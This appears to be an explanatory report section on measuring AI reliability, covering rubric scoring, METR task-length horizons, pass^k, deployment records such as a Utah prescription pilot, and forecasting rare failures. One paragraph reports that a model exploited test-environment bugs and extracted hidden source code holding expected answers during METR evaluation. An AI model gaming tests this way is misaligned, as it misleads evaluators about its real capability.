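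### Incomplete answers and dangerous ones

A low rubric score can mean that an answer was incomplete rather than harmful. *Cura 1T* (2026), a developer's paper on another medical model, examined the base model's HealthBench failures and found that omissions outnumbered penalties for harmful or misleading content. *Position* (2026) classified 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional and found that 150 had little to do with medicine, covering matters such as formatting or asking for context. Another 28 contradicted the relevant medical guideline, so a model could lose points for following it. A language model did most of this classification, and the researchers estimate that at most 3% of its verdicts are wrong.

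The lowest-scoring answer to a health question can be the safest one. In an invented example, a user has severe chest pain. An answer earns 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining the urgency and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and it loses 8 for suggesting that they drive themselves to hospital. One answer says only "Call an ambulance now" and scores 10 out of 20, or 0.50. Another meets all three criteria but adds that driving is fine if the user feels able, and scores 12 out of 20, or 0.60. Worst-at-2 is therefore 0.50, the score of the safe answer.

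Evaluators can avoid this by recording whether each answer contains an error that a physician would consider dangerous, rather than adding penalties to a total. They can then calculate the chance that all k answers are free of such errors, which is pass^k with safety as the criterion for passing. If 1% of a model's answers to a question contain a dangerous error, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 people who ask that question will receive one, even though the average score may hardly change.

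## Task length at 50% and 80% success

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. METR, a research organisation, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reports the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of these horizons the most famous in AI. The chart usually shows the 50% horizon. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter and easy to mistake for a measure of consistent success.

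### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with automatic checks. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours of human work. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for the rest, it uses estimates. The horizon therefore measures difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals start with about as little background as a new employee, so somebody who knew the project could often finish sooner.

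The agent attempts each task about six to eight times. METR then fits a curve to its success rates:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. Setting the success rate to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

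If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.6, it is a tenth. Both horizons come from a fitted curve, so an 80% horizon of 27 minutes doesn't mean METR gave the agent a set of 27-minute tasks and saw it succeed on 80% of them.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

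### Hours at 50%, minutes at 80%

The 50% and 80% horizons can differ by a factor of ten. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) gives METR's results for that model on the older set of tasks. The table's figures for GPT-5 are from METR's report, as given in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% divided by 50% |
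|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. The values for Mythos Preview date from May 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would make the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon at most 0.25.

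The differences between these ratios may not mean much. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the older tasks ran from 1 h 50 min to 21 hours. The first two rows also predate METR's correction of a software mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR (2026) compared how well several kinds of curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same β for every model did best. Under that curve, all models would have the same ratio, so Opus 4.5's unusually low 0.09 could be largely noise.

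The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, there is little evidence of how long tasks must be before its success rate falls to 50%. Human completion times are also uncertain for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, METR has measured times for five and estimates for the other 26.

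Cheating can make the result even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such runs. METR considered none of these values reliable. Its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

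### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute of work that a task would take a person. Its success rate then halves with every additional h of task length, as a radioactive substance decays:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

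If t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, the success rate is 80% when t/h = log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, and 99% when t/h = log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success on each subtask.

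If the failure rate were constant, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 27 minutes. All three ratios in the table are well below the 0.32 that a constant rate implies. The agents therefore did worse on short tasks than a constant rate would predict, given how they did on long ones.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

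success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the chance of failing per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every AI model. The values cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved, while people taking the same tests had a k of about 0.37. The next table applies these values to an agent or person with a 50% horizon of five hours.

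| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 97 min | 4 min |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 45 min | 16 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 14 min | 0.2 seconds |

The last value is shorter than any task in METR's set, so it shows the risk of extending these curves too far and is not a finding about people. Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. Ord slightly favours the Weibull and concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, even though much useful work would require that success rate.

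METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have similar trends. But the growth rate doesn't determine the starting point, and an agent that failed 2% of even the simplest tasks would have no 99% horizon.

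### Why the curve is so flat

One possible reason for the small ratios is that the failure rate falls during a task. An agent might make most of its fatal mistakes early, for instance by misreading the instructions. But METR's curve compares different tasks of different lengths and doesn't show when in a run the agent went wrong, and several other factors could also flatten the curve.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer. Suppose the failure rate is constant throughout each task, but the success rate halves with every hour of task length on half the tasks and with every ten hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is 2 h 36 min and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes. The ratio is 0.24, compared with 0.32 if every task had the same constant failure rate. The combined failure rate appears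 to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks also have a surprisingly large effect on both horizons. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A model can therefore get a longer 50% horizon by failing more easy tasks, which is a good reason to check the underlying results when interpreting a single horizon.

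The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. If some tasks recorded as 20 minutes really take an hour and others take seven minutes, success will seem to fall more gradually with task length than it does. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%, which would change a ratio of 80% to 50% horizons from 0.10 to 0.17. METR stresses that both adjustments are very uncertain.

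METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking them into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the pace of improvement is better established than any one model's horizon.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using results from 26 models on the 228 tasks, he found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 fall within this range.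 A slight change in either model's success rate could move its 80% horizon by many minutes, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from the difference between 25 and 27 minutes.

### What an 80% horizon says about one task

METR's curve pools tasks of similar length, so even a perfectly measured 80% horizon would not show how often an agent succeeds at any particular task. Like average accuracy, it can't distinguish an agent that succeeds in 80% of its trials at every task from one that always solves 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

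METR says that a 50% success rate reflects both differences between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task, and gives some evidence from GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on each task, it would have passed all of six attempts on fewer than 2% of them, so its results depended heavily on which task it had.

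One of METR's alternative curves allows tasks of the same length to have different success probabilities. However, it fixes the variance of those probabilities at a tenth of the largest possible value, while the variance in GPT-5's results appears to be nearer two-thirds of that value. With METR's setting, the curve predicts that an agent would pass all eight attempts on only about 2% of tasks at its 50% horizon. The curve may still give a reasonable average, but it would be a poor guide to how often the agent can repeat a success.

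In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and notes that there is plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low threshold, but a higher one would not resolve his objection, because a 95% horizon would also be an average over tasks. An agent could fail occasionally on every task at its 95% horizon, whereas GPT-5 was apparently dependable on a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon.

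Evaluators can separate these cases using the results of repeated attempts at each task, which METR already collects. They could replace each task's success rate with its estimated pass^k and fit the curve again. The length at which pass^4 crosses 80%, for example, would be a horizon for consistent success averaged over tasks. Evaluators could also publish the shares of tasks at each length that the agent always, sometimes and never solved, as METR did for GPT-5.

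Six or eight attempts per task are enough for an average of this kind, but too few to judge an agent's reliability on a single task. If an agent succeeds in all six attempts, its true success probability could still be as low as 61%, by the usual 95% bound. If it succeeds in all eight, the probability could be as low as 69%. Showing that an agent succeeds at least 80% of the time on a task chosen in advance takes 14 successes in 14 attempts. Doing this for all 228 tasks would take 3,192 runs per model, more than twice as many as METR makes now.

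### Long chains of simple steps

A more direct way to study length is to lengthen one simple job, which keeps the kind of work the same. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps without an error. This is Ord's constant failure rate, measured per step instead of per minute.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
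|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the chain of steps a model can complete at a given success rate ten times as long, although a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and test how well real models match it. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model didn't have to plan anything or know any facts, so a wrong total meant it had carried out a simple instruction badly.

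Larger models kept a running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the chain went on, so the errors were not independent. The growing length of the conversation only partly explained the drop. Models also made more new mistakes when wrong answers were inserted into the record of earlier turns. This happened with larger models too, but not with models trained to reason before answering.

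A small rise in a model's error rate can undo much of the benefit of a low initial rate. If the rate started at 0.1% and grew by 0.01 percentage points with every step, the model would have a 50% chance of completing about 110 steps, compared with 693 if the rate stayed at 0.1%.

These models became more likely to fail as a job went on, whereas Hamilton's curves imply that agents become less likely to fail. Both could be true, because a model keeping a running total had no way to discover an earlier mistake, while METR's agents can run their code, see an error and repair it. Alternatively, the failure rate could fall only because the tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones. Evaluators could find out which explanation is right by reading failed runs on METR's longer tasks and marking where each agent made the mistake it never corrected.

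## What deployed systems show about repeated success

All the results so far come from tests in which researchers chose the tasks and could repeat them. Companies that run agents for real customers see far more attempts, but they can rarely calculate pass^k from their records. For example, an airline's agent rebooks a passenger's flight once, and the next passenger has a different fare and destination, so the log contains one trial each of many tasks. The airline can use the log to calculate average accuracy over its real mix of requests, but not to determine whether a failed request would fail again.

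The log also omits failures that nobody notices. In the simulated business workflows of *One Success Isn't Reliability*, most failed trials changed the records and ended normally. A company without an answer key might count many such cases as successes. People also repair failures. If a customer asks a second time for a refund and gets it, the company may record one resolved case, a measure closer to pass@2 than to pass^2.

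### Substitutes for repeated trials

Companies can instead count events that suggest a failure, but each count misses some failures and includes events that aren't failures.

| Event | Failures it misses | Events it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|
| A person intervenes | Errors that nobody notices in time | A user changes their mind or wants to do the next step |
| A customer reopens a case | Customers who give up | A new problem filed under the old case |
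| Someone reverses an action, such as a refund | Errors that nobody finds or can undo | A correct action that no longer suits the customer |

All three counts also depend on how closely people watch the agent. A company that stops checking its agent's work will record fewer corrections, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

### Short runs with human checks

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they keep them dependable. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about supervision, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent would have a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 61% chance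 of completing 50. Teams also limited steps for other reasons, such as speed.

The paper concludes that reliability is the main obstacle for these teams, but the survey evidence for this is thin. Eleven of 29 respondents (38%) ranked "core technical performance" as their biggest challenge, and that category covers speed, scalability and computing resources as well as reliability. With so few respondents, the share among similar practitioners could be anywhere from about 21% to 58%.

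In the interviews, one team described an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The team learns of some errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Another team's agent investigates faults in online services and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Some teams have a second model score their agent's answers, and experts check the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. The teams need that sample to estimate how many errors the scoring misses.

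Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and studied teams whose agents had reached at least the pilot stage. They recorded teams' practices, not failure rates, so their results can't show how much the step limits improve reliability. Because of those limits, most of these agents also provide little evidence about long unsupervised runs.

### Counting interventions

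Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns. They also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

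Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, but this does not show that the agent works worse for them. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users could also produce the same numbers by noticing more of the agent's mistakes. For example, if the agent makes a mistake in 10% of turns, users who catch half the mistakes will interrupt 5% of turns, and users who catch nine-tenths will interrupt 9%.

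Many interruptions also have little to do with mistakes. Claude classified 500,000 of them and found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. But an average of 3.3 could mean three or four interventions in every session, or ten in a third of the sessions and none in the rest. The share of sessions that succeed with no intervention would be more informative, though it still wouldn't show whether an agent can repeat a success. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of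 fewer than two sessions per person, so it offers few chances to see someone give the agent the same job again.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers used agents for tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, and more than half of the successes over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If the agents had succeeded at 80% of these tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. They might have completed more if left alone, since researchers may sometimes have stepped in unnecessarily.

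An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 1,000 tasks included 600 successes, 200 failures and 200 uncertain outcomes, the reported success rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be anything from 60% to 80%.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot in Utah provides more direct evidence of how often people disagree with an AI system's decisions. It began in January 2026, according to TechTarget, and lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for common drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with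 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, and the reviewers considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious. The table converts these figures into counts per 100 requests, assuming that the reviewers' verdicts on escalations apply to all 28.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 66 | 6, by asking for more information |
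| Pass the request to a physician | 19 | 9, by calling this too cautious |

The physicians disagreed with about 15% of the decisions and considered more than half of those too cautious. A single correction rate would count an unnecessary referral the same as an unsafe renewal.

When a physician asked for more information before a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. But the second physicians saw only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Some disagreement is normal, though. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

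About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Its own physicians did the reviews, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. The pilot is also small, and even 250 patients without a serious error would be consistent with a serious-error rate of up to 1.2%, by the usual 95% bound.

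Prescription renewals are one of the few real tasks that recur in nearly the same form. A patient who renews a drug every 90 days makes about four requests a year. If physicians had an independent 91% chance of agreeing with each recommended renewal, they would agree with all four for 69% of patients. If they always disagreed about the same patients, that figure would be 91%. The published figures combine all the requests, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth, but Doctronic could find out by grouping its records by patient and drug. The result would only resemble pass^4, because a patient's health can change between renewals.

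Physicians will check less as the pilot expands. Fierce Healthcare reports that they will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas Healthesystems says they will review every AI decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. If the AI made ten serious mistakes in 1,000 renewals, a full review would cover all ten, but a random 10% sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time. A newer Utah pilot, which prescribes acne treatments, will also eventually move to monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

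### One product at two dates

The Utah results cover five months combined, so they don't show a trend. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches. The AI Overviews, which are the answers that appear above search results, were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had switched to a newer model.

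If Oumi used the same questions both times, Google answered between 76% and 85% of them correctly in both rounds. Up to 9% of the questions could therefore have gone from a right answer to a wrong one while the average improved. Oumi also found that the share of correct answers that users couldn't verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. Google says the study has "serious holes", and TechSpot points out that Oumi used AI tools for the evaluation, which may have made errors.

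### Comparing field records with experiments

OpenAI's figure fits the experiments on task length, in which agents succeed less often on longer tasks. The agents OpenAI's researchers used also needed more steering as tasks became more complex. The insurance agent's delayed feedback shows that failures can go unnoticed in real work, as they could in the simulated workflows.

None of these records can show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks, as they were in the repeated trials. People also choose which tasks to give an agent. If they stop giving it the tasks it always fails, the company's success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

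A company could investigate this by picking finished cases at random, restoring a copy of its records to their earlier state, and running the agent on each case eight times. This would give pass^8 for the company's real mix of requests. Someone would still have to decide the correct outcome for each case, and cases that involved a conversation would need a simulated customer, which can make mistakes.

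### From a thousand trials to a million uses

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 trials, but it will occur about 100 times in a million uses. Repeating the same tasks helps detect only some of these rare failures. If every request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, 20 trials of each of 1,000 tasks have an 86% chance of including at least one failure. But if the agent always fails at one unusual request that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the total, a random sample of 1,000 tasks will probably not include that request, and repeating those tasks will not reveal the failure.

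Multiplying an error rate by the number of uses can also mislead. TechSpot multiplies a one-in-ten error rate by about 5 trillion Google searches a year to get more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an AI answer and that real searches are as hard as the test questions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict rare failures from a much smaller test. The method measures each query's probability of producing a bad answer, instead of only whether one answer was bad. A query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer will almost certainly look safe in a single trial, but its probability helps to predict how risky the worst query in a larger set will be.

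The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the sample and converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to rarer queries. For the riskiest query expected among n queries, this gives

−log(p) ≈ A × n^(−d)

where A and d are constants estimated from the sample. The curves that Brown and colleagues found for pass@k have the same form. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest query has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer among 100 queries, and a 1 in 10,000 chance among 1,000. The formula then predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

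Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

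For most of these tests, the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. This is much harder for an agent, which can fail in many ways over a long series of actions. In a smaller experiment where whole answers were judged, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Doing the same for 1,000 agent tasks would take at least 100,000 trials.

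The forecasts also covered query sets at most 1,000 times as large as the sample and drawn from the same source. But real requests change over time. If an airline introduces a new baggage rule in June, a forecast based on its customers' requests in May can't account for mistakes about that rule.
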